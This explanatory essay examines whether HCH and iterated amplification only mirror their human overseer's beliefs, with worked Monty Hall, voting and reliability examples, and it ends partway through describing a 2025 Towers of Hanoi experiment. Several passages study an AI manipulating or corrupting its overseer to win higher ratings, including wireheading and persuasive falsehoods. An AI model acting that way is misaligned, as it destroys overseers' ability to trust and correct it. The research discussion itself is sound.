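# Whether HCH and Iterated Amplification Converge on the Overseer's Existing Beliefs

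## The overseer, the tree of copies and the training loop

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. In it, a person answers questions with the help of copies of himself, each of whom has the same help. Iterated amplification is a method for training AI models that approximates this arrangement, with the model standing in for the copies. The person in both is called the overseer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described HCH in 2016 and set out iterated amplification with two co-authors in a 2018 paper. Critics have long suspected that a system built from one person's answers can only repeat that person's opinions. Defenders have replied that enough small steps can lead him to conclusions he would at first have rejected.

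To train a model, somebody has to supply good answers for it to copy, or at least tell good answers from bad ones. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point to tasks where a lone human can do neither, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Training on eventual outcomes is possible in principle, but learning is very slow when feedback takes years to arrive. They propose that the overseer break the hard question into easier ones, get help with those, and combine the results. This process then provides the training signal.

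### The tree

Christiano reissued his definition of HCH on the forum LessWrong, under his username. In it paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, imagines a man named Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. For any question, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on down. Write H(Q, M) for Hugh's answer to question Q when he can put questions of his own to M. HCH is then a rule for answering questions that satisfies

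HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH) for every Q.

Drawn out, this is a tree. The root is the copy who receives the original question, and a leaf is a copy who answers without consulting anyone. Christiano called it the best way he had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", and added that it had plenty of problems. (One of them is that more than one set of answers may satisfy the equation when the consulting never ends.)

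A commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion could end. If Hugh passes every question to the machine, each copy will do the same and nobody will do any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh should answer whatever he can and split whatever he can't into smaller questions, which is called decomposition. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would settle it and send each to a separate copy. The copy with the first lemma may need smaller lemmas, and so on until some copy can write down a proof. Each proof then goes back to whoever asked for it. Kennaway granted that this would work if the questions kept getting smaller, but he doubted that it gained anything, because he thought the result would be "the same answer that unaided Hugh would have got, but faster".

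Whether Kennaway is right depends largely on what he meant by "unaided". Rafael Harth observed in a later comment on the same post that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, the person and the time each copy has to think. An unaided Hugh with a thousand years to think could reach very different conclusions from one with an hour. If Kennaway meant the Hugh with a thousand years, he may be right, but the tree could still contradict everything Hugh would say today. The comparison is more useful if the unaided answer is the one a single copy would give with the same hour as the others and nobody to consult.

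Some variants of HCH add features to the plain tree. In Strong HCH, for example, Hugh can send follow-up messages to a copy he has already consulted, as Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains.

### The loop

Nobody can build the tree, so paulfchristiano also defined versions that a machine could run. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what the human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He warned against confusing this with P's prediction of HCH itself, which would generally be a better prediction but is harder to implement. HCHᴾ and its variants cannot be more capable than the algorithm they use.

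Iterated amplification turns the idea into a training procedure. Call the overseer H and the current model X. Amplification means letting H answer with the help of several copies of X, and Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the combined team. H receives a question Q and poses a subquestion, which X answers. H may pose another in light of that reply, and after a fixed number of these exchanges he writes his answer to Q. Distillation is the next step, in which a model learns to produce the team's answer directly, without the team. The improved model then takes the place of the old one among H's helpers:

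Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ)).

The 2018 implementation departed from the formula by running the steps in parallel and adding a second model, H′. This model learned to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies, so that the researchers didn't need H for every training example. H was itself a hand-written program in those experiments. At the start X answers at random, so X first learns the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those too, and the loop continues.

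According to Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, the version of amplification that trains by imitation arrives at HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Short of that limit, the model copies the tree imperfectly. In the runs that Christiano and colleagues report, X was always less accurate than the team it was learning from. The trained model also has no tree inside it. Each round of training uses a single step of decomposition and then discards it, and the model may solve the problem in a quite different way. A proof that HCH would overcome a false belief would therefore not show that the trained model does so, and a model might avoid an error that the tree repeats.

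The training loop also has no independent source of correct answers. OpenAI compares it to expert iteration, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, except that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a program that misjudges the opening will lose games until training corrects the error. Iterated amplification relies only on how the overseer divides questions and combines answers, so if that process doesn't expose an error, no later stage of the loop will.

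### Imitation and approval

Distillation comes in two kinds, which treat the overseer's beliefs differently. Imitation training rewards the model for giving the answer the amplified overseer would give. Approval training rewards it for answers the amplified overseer rates highly, an idea Christiano had been hopeful about since 2014.

Hubinger shows that approval training does not in general lead to HCH. Its limit is a tree in which humans alternate with models, each model choosing whatever will win the most approval from a human who consults another such model. He notes that these models might come up with arguments no human would have thought of, which helps if people are better at recognising good ideas than at producing them, but that they might also learn to write things that sound convincing and are wrong. The limit could be HCH if the overseer scored each answer only by how close it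 was to what he would have said before seeing it, but he would then lose the chance of hearing something new.

paulfchristiano had defined the corresponding ideal, max-HCHᴬ, as the output of a reinforcement learning algorithm A when it maximizes the evaluation of a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. His guess was that this version could probably match the full ability of the algorithm underneath, and that HCHᴾ probably could not.

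### The Monty Hall problem, worked twice

Suppose the overseer is wrong about a well-known puzzle. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and there are goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, tossing a coin if he could open either. He then lets the contestant switch to the door that is still closed. Switching wins two times in three, but the overseer, unaided, answers that it makes no difference because two doors remain and each must have a chance of one half.

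In one tree, the root asks three copies what switching yields for each place the car can be.

| Car behind | Host opens | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or door 3 | loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | wins |

Each leaf works out one row, which a person can do correctly whatever they believe about the puzzle. The root knows that the three places are equally likely, so the chance of winning by switching is ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 1 = ⅔. He began the hour believing it was one half and now reports two thirds, although nobody in the tree knew anything he didn't.

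In another tree, the host has opened door 3 and the root asks a copy whether the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. The copy has the same intuition as the root and says yes. He has overlooked how the host chose which door to open. If the car were behind door 1, the contestant's pick, the host would have opened door 3 only half the time. If it were behind door 2, he would have had to open door 3. The odds are therefore two to one in favour of door 2. Every other copy makes the same mistake, so the root reports one half. Adding a hundred more leaves, or further levels of copies who put the same question to one another, would not correct the error.

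The training loop can also either correct the overseer's mistake or preserve it. In the early rounds the overseer works alone, so the model learns to output "one half" for the whole puzzle and the correct answer for each row of the table. If the overseer later splits the puzzle by the position of the car, the model supplies three correct rows, he writes "two thirds", and the next model learns to output that directly. If he asks about the closed doors instead, the model returns his own mistake, and the training target in round fifty is the same as in round one. Either outcome persists however many more rounds are run. Which one occurs depends on the subquestion he chooses and has little to do with the amount of copying.

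Approval training reduces that dependence. A model that can write anything could show the table to an overseer who would never have asked for it, and get a high rating if he found the table convincing. It could also write "one half" and immediately get a high rating from an overseer who already believes that answer.

### Four claims

The complaint that HCH only returns what its overseer already believed can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

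The simplest form of convergence is mirroring, where the amplified system gives the same answer the overseer would give unaided. This doesn't always happen, as the tree that works through the table shows. An experiment could test whether it usually happens by collecting questions that people get wrong on their own, having the same people answer them by decomposition, and counting how often the wrong answer stays the same. Questions they get right on their own wouldn't help, because mirroring and a good method would both give the right answer. The experiment would also need to check whether changed answers are correct, since people may replace one mistake with another.

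A stronger charge is entrenchment, the claim that more consultation makes the system more confident in the unaided answer, whatever the evidence. The tree that asks about the closed doors does not establish this, because an unchanged answer implies nothing about confidence. But a careless person at the root could easily become more confident when the copies agree with him. Suppose he starts at even odds that his answer of "one half" is correct, and thinks each copy is four times as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. Ten copies agree. If their errors were independent, the odds would now be 4¹⁰ to 1, more than a million to one. But the copies think alike, so hearing all ten is no more informative than hearing one, and the odds should be 4 to 1. To find entrenchment, an experimenter has to record confidence as well as answers, and show that confidence in the unaided answer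 rises with the number of copies or rounds on questions where that answer is wrong, even when the evidence available to the copies contradicts it.

Others concede that answers can change but argue that the system reaches only what the overseer accepts after hearing the argument. A stubborn root might receive the three correct rows and still insist that two doors mean even odds. The answer would then stay at one half although every leaf was right. Cases like this, where good subanswers reach the root and only his refusal keeps the answer from changing, would support the claim. The evidence against it would be a conclusion that the system returns and that the overseer still rejects after seeing the whole argument. Deep trees might produce one, since the root reads only what his immediate helpers report and each copy may approve his own step without seeing the rest. A persuasive falsehood from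 an approval-trained model would not count against the claim, because the overseer did accept it. He can protect himself by being harder to persuade, but he will then reject some true claims too, and paulfchristiano notes that a more guarded human makes the system less capable.

The last claim is that the system can change its answers but not its standards of evidence. The root who reported two thirds gave up his hunch because he already accepted that counting equally likely cases settles a question about chance. The same table would not persuade an overseer who trusts only trials he has watched himself. The claim would be supported if answers changed whenever an argument met the overseer's starting standards and stayed fixed, however large the tree, whenever an argument needed a new standard. An overseer who came to rely on a kind of argument he had dismissed at the outset would be evidence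 against it. But a defender of the claim could always reply that the overseer was persuaded by some deeper standard he had held from the beginning, so the claim can be refuted only if the experimenter writes the standards down before the consulting starts.

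## 2014 to 2016: approval after reflection

HCH grew out of a simpler proposal with one overseer and one machine. In December 2014 Christiano described an approval-directed agent in a post preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. The overseer is again Hugh, and the agent is called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Giving an answer is also an action, so Arthur chooses what to assert by the same rule.

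Christiano admitted that such an agent would not be optimal. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh would judge to be good, which may not be the moves a chess program should play. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so its decisions are limited by whichever of the two is less capable. If Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings exactly, it does what Hugh would have told it to do.

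He gave several reasons why the limit might not matter much. Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so he can oversee many agents without spending his time on it. He can also think for far longer than any real decision would justify, and use powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. He can rate very small steps, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next, and an agent that makes billions of these choices a second could end up much smarter than he is. Arthur can also help Hugh become a better overseer. The first reason leaves Hugh's opinions unchanged, but the others either have a better informed Hugh give the rating or build a decision from small steps without Hugh ever judging the whole.

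The phrase "at length" can therefore change which answer Arthur gives. Suppose Hugh would rate an unfamiliar answer at 0.2 on sight. Arthur thinks there is a 70% chance that a few hours' work would raise Hugh's rating to 0.9, and a 30% chance that it would stay at 0.2. The expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Arthur chooses this answer over a familiar one that Hugh would rate at 0.6 with or without that work, even though Hugh would have rejected the unfamiliar answer on sight.

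How Hugh uses the scale also affects which risks Arthur takes and how confident it sounds. Christiano imagined a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh should either mark down risks that Arthur had no good reason to take, or penalize a collapse far more than needless caution. Similarly, an overseer who marks answers only as right or wrong encourages Arthur to state the most likely answer and leave out its doubts.

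### Approval-directed bootstrapping

Three weeks later, Christiano suggested that the agent, Arthur, could improve the overseer, Hugh, which would in turn make Arthur a better agent. He defined an action's rating as what Hugh would say if Arthur asked him to rate the action instead of taking it. Hugh may consult Arthur before replying. Arthur's replies to Hugh are also actions, which Hugh would rate with Arthur's help, so the definition covers an endless series of ratings before Arthur has done anything.

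In practice, the real Hugh would rate a random sample of the actions Arthur proposed, and a model would learn to predict his judgments from those ratings. An untrained Arthur would be little help to Hugh, so he would make the early ratings more or less unaided. His ratings would improve as Arthur learned to give better help, much as in the later training loop. Christiano expected this improvement to continue until it was limited by technology rather than by the overseer.

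At each stage, the overseer has to judge an agent slightly smarter than himself, so the procedure assumes that thinking for a long time can make up for his lesser ability. It also assumes that the agent isn't hiding relevant information, as a commenter pointed out when Christiano reissued the 2014 post. Hugh only has to judge the next step correctly, so neither assumption requires him to know the final answer in advance.

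### Whether the overseer can recognise an improvement

Christiano expected, but didn't prove, that the process would "converge to the desired limit". According to the Arbital post, this requires only that simple overseers approve of scaling up to more powerful ones and can recognise appropriate improvements. Approval is fairly easy, because a modest person may want a wiser overseer without knowing what one would look like. Recognising an improvement is harder, and whether an overseer can do it depends on where its flaw lies.

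If Hugh is bad at long division, he can still choose the better of two calculators by multiplying the results back. But suppose he wrongly treats agreement among copies of one person as independent evidence. To choose between two candidates to replace him as overseer, he tests them on 100 questions to which he thinks he knows the answers. His flaw has led him to the wrong answer on ten. One candidate lacks the flaw and gets all 100 right, but agrees with Hugh on only 90. Hugh therefore promotes the other, who shares the flaw and agrees with him on all 100. The new overseer then uses the same test to choose a successor. A longer test with the same proportion of errors would have the same result.

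Outside evidence could help Hugh choose the sound candidate. If events had settled five of the ten questions and Hugh had corrected his answer key, both candidates would match it on 95. With six corrected, the sound candidate would win 96 to 94. Hugh might need fewer corrections if they made him doubt his remaining answers, but he would have to see a pattern in his mistakes, and a flaw in how he judges evidence could prevent that.

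Christiano had considered an extreme case of this in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, a forerunner of HCH. He imagined taking a few days over each question, with a machine to consult, and defined his considered judgment by much the same equation as HCH. The machine gives the answers he would give with its help, so further reflection leaves them unchanged. He conceded that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's knee-jerk reaction. In that case the machine would mirror the child's existing beliefs, however much the child consulted it.

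Christiano replied that adults may have passed a threshold. Unlike a four-year-old, they know to ask how they should approach a question, and a few days give them time to use the answer. He thought the threshold was fairly clear in chess, where the child would play terribly even with unlimited consultation but an adult could probably play perfectly by asking about each possible move. But political economy lacks the definite result that ends every line of play in chess, and an adult who asks how to approach it may get back the method that misled him. Christiano accepted that without a threshold, the child's failure would strongly suggest that adults will fail too, though he thought adults' considered judgment would probably still be much wiser than they are.

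He also listed some precautions. Before each step, Hugh could ask whether it might introduce an error, and before reading an answer, he could ask whether reading it would lead him into a mistake. He could also split the work into smaller pieces, or repeat a comparison by a different method to see whether the results agree. This last check seems the most useful against a shared error, because two methods may contradict each other even when Hugh trusts both. The other checks mostly rely on the judgment that may be at fault.

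Christiano compared the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where a step meant to correct errors can add more than it removes. His intuition was that careful work would remove them faster. A simple model shows what this requires. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, f the share of wrong answers that each round repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − f)eₙ + s(1 − eₙ),

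and if f and s stay fixed and aren't both zero, the share of wrong answers tends towards s/(s + f). Starting with 30% wrong:

| Repaired each round (f) | Spoiled each round (s) | Wrong after one round | Wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 27.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 20% | 42.5% | 80% |
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Even the favourable case doesn't remove every error. The values of f and s need not stay fixed, and bootstrapping is supposed to produce overseers who repair more and spoil less. But if a flaw in the overseer keeps him from seeing that a belief is wrong, f starts at zero for that belief, and improvements elsewhere raise it only if they provide a new way to check the belief. The convergence claim is therefore plausible for errors that leave traces Hugh can recognise, but unsupported for errors in how he recognises mistakes.

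### Bad priors and long reflection

Christiano's strongest argument against permanent error concerned the AI's prior, the probabilities it holds before it considers the evidence. An AI that pursues a fixed goal might never correct a sufficiently bad prior. According to the Arbital post, an approval-directed agent is not committed to its starting assumptions. It can change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, and it will search for flaws if Hugh wants it to.

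About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he extended this to priors about logical facts. The procedure that finds the highest-rated action may implicitly rely on such a prior, but the agent wouldn't try to pass that prior on to later AI systems. The agent would defer to the overseer's considered view of which prior those systems should use.

This protects against an accident in the design of the machine, but it also gives Hugh's own prior more influence. Suppose Hugh gives odds of a million to one against some hypothesis, and the evidence favours it by a thousand to one. After reasoning perfectly, he still gives odds of a thousand to one against, and Arthur will predict that rating. If the original odds were a mistake, Hugh can approve an inquiry into where they came from, but Arthur has no reason to start one unless Hugh suspects the mistake. Christiano made a similar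 point about whether a reasoner can responsibly doubt its own reasoning, writing that approval-direction makes the agent behave cautiously but "just defers the problem to the human overseer".

Christiano thought Hugh could guide an AI's choice well enough if he knew everything the AI knew, even if he knew nothing more. In his example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the AI's evidence and the time the AI has to think, not where the diamond actually is. This makes the reflection far less demanding, as long as Hugh can understand that evidence.

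Christiano acknowledged that it was an open question whether the overseer could judge the system's decisions. Training on real ratings requires real sessions, perhaps a week long, between people and existing AI systems, and these might not inform a person well enough to judge the next system's decisions. He also acknowledged that the system might optimise its actions so strongly for approval that just looking at one would distort the overseer's judgment.

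More time also has risks, since a person who thought for a very long time might care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Christiano therefore preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, when his values and beliefs were unlikely to drift far from reality. More powerful overseers could come later, in small steps, each with help from the assistants already available.

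A short session is safer because it gives Hugh less opportunity to follow an unexpected line of thought. But he may need to follow one to reach a true conclusion that he now rejects. Christiano answers that Hugh can reach it through many short steps. Hugh then has to judge correctly which steps are improvements.

### HCH as enlightened judgment

In January 2016 paulfchristiano gave this idea a precise form in HCH, which specifies a person's "enlightened judgment" using many short reflections instead of one very long one. He defined HCHᴾ, which imitates the assisted Hugh; max-HCHᴬ, which is optimized for his approval; and HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ, in which a market predicts what a person will say after consulting that same market.

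In paulfchristiano's best case, each version would be as capable as the algorithm or traders it used and would agree with the person's enlightened judgment. He suggested that HCH itself could evaluate the agreement. That would show whether a version matches HCH but not whether HCH is right, because a version that repeats Hugh's mistake will pass if HCH repeats it too. He hoped for good results only when the human was suitably prudent and wise, and he did not know whether such a human could keep the system both capable and faithful to the human's own judgment.

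A commenter, cousin_it, asked paulfchristiano what an ordinary person could learn through a tree with ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to ask. paulfchristiano guessed, without experimental evidence, that this was roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to understanding general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass one another pointers to information. He added that most people were less optimistic. Someone without calculus might well dismiss some of general relativity's claims on first hearing, so his guess implies that HCH can overturn strong intuitions.

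Imitation and approval let in a conclusion the overseer disbelieves at different points. Suppose Hugh is sure that a true mathematical conjecture is false. Under imitation training, Hugh has to produce the correct answer with the help available to him. If the copies never find a proof, or the root rejects it, HCHᴾ provides no correct answer to imitate.

Under approval training, as with the Monty Hall table, the algorithm can offer Hugh a proof that no copy of him would have found. But it must first propose that proof, and an algorithm that learns only from answers it has tried may settle too early on "the conjecture is false" and rarely try anything else. An algorithm that can predict Hugh's ratings of unfamiliar arguments is more likely to propose the proof. With either algorithm, the assisted Hugh must still prefer the new answer when he sees it.

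According to the Arbital post, an agent built from parts that Hugh oversees separately may make decisions too subtle for him to understand. Christiano regarded this as an advantage. The system can therefore reach a conclusion that Hugh would still reject, even though he approved of each step. But he may also not notice when steps that look sound separately don't fit together.

### An evaluator built from the current overseer

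Any system that can change Hugh's mind with a good argument might also change it with a bad one. In the discussion that followed the 2014 proposal, a commenter imagined an argument that would give Hugh alien values and make him rate Arthur highly, and asked whether Arthur would show it to him. Christiano replied that the answer depends on which Hugh supplies the ratings.

| Rater | Do nothing | Show the argument |
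|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after reading it | 0.2 | 1.0 |

An agent that wants the highest rating it will actually receive shows the argument, because the altered Hugh would then rate it 1.0, while the present Hugh would rate doing nothing 0.9. Arthur compares the ratings that the same rater would give to both actions. If p is the probability that the rater is already the altered Hugh, the expected rating is 0.9 − 0.7p for doing nothing and 0.1 + 0.9p for showing the argument, so Arthur shows it only if p is above one half. Christiano granted that an agent that expected someone to corrupt its overseer might act on that expectation and so cause the corruption.

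Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, related this idea to the wider problem of wireheading in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to predict and maximise its reward, so it has an incentive to tamper with the source of that reward. Demski called this the easy problem of wireheading. Designers can avoid it by making the agent score plans with its current utility function, which will usually give a low score to a plan to rewrite that function. But if the function measures how much a human likes the plan, the agent may manipulate the human instead, which is the hard problem. Approval-directed agents address this by having the human judge individual actions from inside the decision process.

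Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, returned to the comparison in 2026. In his explanation, the agent submits its plan to brainwash the human to the human as he is now, before any brainwashing, and he objects. A real person couldn't judge every plan this way, because even a human considers several plans a second, and a useful AI might consider trillions. The AI therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and Byrnes, following Demski, asks what happens when the substitute and the real person would disagree.

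*Stable Pointers to Value II* also shows how a learned judge can go wrong. Suppose an AI learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. The definition "whatever the labellers marked as building a bridge" will fit the examples at least as well as the intended meaning. Likewise, "what Hugh would call true" fits Hugh's ratings at least as well as "what is true", and better wherever he is mistaken. Demski suggested having people judge the hypotheses directly, partly on invented cases, but they could do so only if the AI could explain its model of the world in terms they understood.

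The other difficulty Byrnes raises is that the overseer may not know enough to judge the AI's plans. An AI inventing new nanotechnology might consider a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The current overseer doesn't know what this means, so a faithful imitation of him can't tell whether the plan is any good. Having the AI judge plans as the overseer would makes him harder to manipulate, but it also limits the AI's thinking to what he understands.

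For beliefs, the two effects are hard to separate. If the argument in the table were sound, the ratings could be exactly the same, because Hugh might dismiss it before reading it and accept it afterward. Arthur's calculation would then block honest persuasion along with manipulation. The present Hugh can avoid this by approving of reading arguments whose conclusions he rejects. He might rate "show me the strongest case against my view" at 0.95 while still thinking his view correct. Whether he reads the arguments for a conclusion he rejects would then depend on which ways of changing his mind he already endorses.

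Byrnes doubts that amplification would solve either problem, partly because he doesn't think imitation can teach a machine how to keep learning. But he sees a human precedent for the evaluator. Someone who takes pride in honesty, and admires a person who prizes it, usually won't use a trick to win that person's praise, because they imagine that person disapproving as soon as they think of the trick. This works even if the admired person is dead or fictional. A commenter asked what would correct this imagined approval if it diverged from what was good, and Byrnes replied that he was describing something brains can do and had no plan for using it. Retraining the imagined overseer on the real one's later judgments would add new knowledge, but it would also add manipulation if the AI had influenced those judgments.

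## 2018: whether splitting a question preserves the overseer's errors

In March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote down his doubts about Christiano's method, which he published as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Most of the exchange is about alignment, but several objections also apply to beliefs, because they concern what happens to a person's flaws in a system made of many copies of him.

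### A system with only its own opinion

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to agree that a whole can lack a property all its parts have. For example, if good people each carry out one small operation of a computer that none of them understands, that doesn't make the computer good. He then imagined copies who know only arithmetic and have one day to work, long enough to learn algebra. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that requires a real command of calculus. If they did it by blindly following rules, no copy could tell whether the result was serving a good purpose or, presumably, whether it was correct.

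Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on good parts to make a good whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because some specific process in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. This reply addresses false beliefs less well than misalignment, because the overseer may already hold a false belief when the first round begins, in which case no harmful process is needed to create it.

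In another objection, Yudkowsky imagined a Go-playing neural network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A naive amplifier trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 iterations, runs the second network for 200 more iterations, and trains again. He argued that if the original network can't improve forever, this process can't either, because the network lacks the outside check that the rules of Go give AlphaGo and "has only whatever opinion it converges to".

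Christiano largely accepted the comparison, agreeing that amplification works no better than if you "let the human think for arbitrarily long". He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people, even with little time each, to "eventually converge to good enough answers". Both men thought the method could reach only what the overseer was already capable of reaching, and they disagreed about how far that was, but neither predicted that it would mirror the overseer's existing beliefs.

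What the overseer can achieve also depends on who he is and how long each copy works. Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things. But he understood that each copy would work for only a day, because nobody could collect enough month-long examples to train on. He also understood that the first agents would be less able than an average human. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent the wheel. Christiano suggested that they find simple tasks on which their expectations differed and test them experimentally.

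### Imperfect copies

Yudkowsky did find imitation very attractive, because an exact imitation of a person has exactly that person's properties, and so training can't have added hidden aims. But such an imitation also has all of the person's mistaken beliefs.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an exact imitation of a person without first building something dangerously intelligent, so he asked what happens with inexact ones. If D is the amount of imperfection the method allows, a D-imitation copies a person to within D, and a DD-imitation copies a team of D-imitations to within D. Yudkowsky wanted reason to believe that the person's good qualities would survive both steps. He thought this depended on the kind of imperfection. A copy exactly like Christiano but five IQ points duller would worry him little. A copy that could merely pass for human might differ from the original in any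 way that people can't detect.

Christiano replied that his approach didn't need exact imitation. He expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place", perhaps so badly that the system would be incompetent, and he called this another problem for amplification to handle. He aimed to ensure that a much less intelligent copy would still be aligned. His reply addresses the copies' motives, so something else has to remove their mistakes.

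One scheme that Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed would train a million different predictors of human behaviour, find questions on which they disagreed, ask a real person for the answer, and discard the predictors that had been wrong. Yudkowsky estimated that this might take 14 million samples for every bad predictor, with each sample requiring a day of a person's thought. Christiano guessed that a small fixed number per bad predictor would be enough, although he had become pessimistic about large ensembles for other reasons. Even a version that needed few samples would miss an error shared by all the predictors, because they would not disagree and so no one would check their answer.

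### Reliability amplification

Small errors add up quickly when every step depends on the last. If answering a question takes a hundred steps and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%.

Christiano had proposed a remedy, reliability amplification, in October 2016. It starts with an agent that usually behaves well but has a small chance ε of behaving as badly as possible. Three copies of the agent discuss a question, and each proposes an answer. They then hold an approval vote, in which each copy endorses as many answers as it likes, and the system picks at random among the answers with the most endorsements.

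If all three copies are sound, so is the result. The chance that two or more are bad is only about 3ε², which is tiny when ε is small, so the main risk is a single bad copy, which has a probability of about 3ε. In that case, using three copies lowers the error rate only if the sound copies can recognise a good answer. If they couldn't, the bad answer would win a third of the time and the error rate would still be ε. If ε is 1% and the bad answer wins only a tenth of the time, the error rate falls to about 0.3%.

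A simpler version in ordinary computing runs a calculation three times and takes the majority result. Christiano pointed out that people's answers are harder to compare, because a question may have many acceptable answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies who choose different good answers can't agree, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1%. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, since a much cleverer bad copy could dominate the discussion. Arguing also leaves them less time to work on the question.

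Amplification makes the system more capable but less reliable, so the two procedures have to alternate. The outcome can depend on the starting error rate. Suppose that each attempt at a question combines ten answers, any one of which can spoil the result, that each round takes the majority of three independent attempts, and that sound attempts always agree.

| Error rate at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
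|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.00002% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 13% | 86% |

Errors die out if their starting rate is below about 0.35% and come to dominate if it is higher. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that the gains would outweigh the losses. If they didn't, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful agent out of weak ones.

All of this assumes that failures are random. A reader of Christiano's proposal noticed that if the agent is very likely to be wrong on some questions, the assumption fails and the scheme makes errors on those questions more likely. For example, if three voters each have a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

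### Voting with a shared error

How much voting helps depends on how much of the error the copies have in common. Take five copies that each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Now suppose half of the error is shared, so that all five copies are wrong together on 5% of questions. On the other 95%, each copy errs independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong on the shared 5% and on only about another 0.1% of all questions.

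| Source of each copy's 10% error | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.9% |
| Half shared | 5.1% |
| All shared | 10% |

Adding voters hardly helps. A thousand copies would remove the last 0.1% and leave the 5%. *Odds Law* (2026) contains a general theorem that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority tends to the chance that a shared cause has left each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If the shared cause only makes the question harder, so that each copy is still right 60% of the time, a large enough vote will give the right answer.

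The paper also gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as that of n correlated voters, n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between voters. In the half-shared example γ is about 0.47, so five copies are equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters by this measure, and adding more copies can't raise that number above about 2.1.

Agreement among the copies is again weaker evidence than it looks. When all five copies give the same answer, the chance that they are wrong is about 1 in 59,000 if their errors are independent, but about 1 in 15 if half the error is shared.

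Arranging the votes in a tree doesn't solve the problem. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers with a shared-failure state much like the one above. In one arrangement, they report to three leads, each of whom passes on the majority view of three workers. With independent errors of 10%, two levels of voting reduce the error rate to 0.2%. But if something has made each worker 60% likely to be wrong, they raise it to 72%. Each level moves the error rate further from 50%, whichever side it started on.

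Redundancy therefore removes slips, which a copy makes on one occasion and not on another, but not convictions, the mistaken beliefs that every copy holds on every attempt. In the chain of a hundred steps, a vote of five at each step would raise the chance that every step succeeds from 37% to 99.9% if all the errors were slips. If convictions accounted for half the chance of error at each step, and were unrelated across steps, the vote would raise it only to 61%.

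### A million steps without an error

Seven years after the exchange, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could avoid slips over a very long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

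A separate call of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, chose each move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because preliminary tests had linked both faults to confused reasoning.

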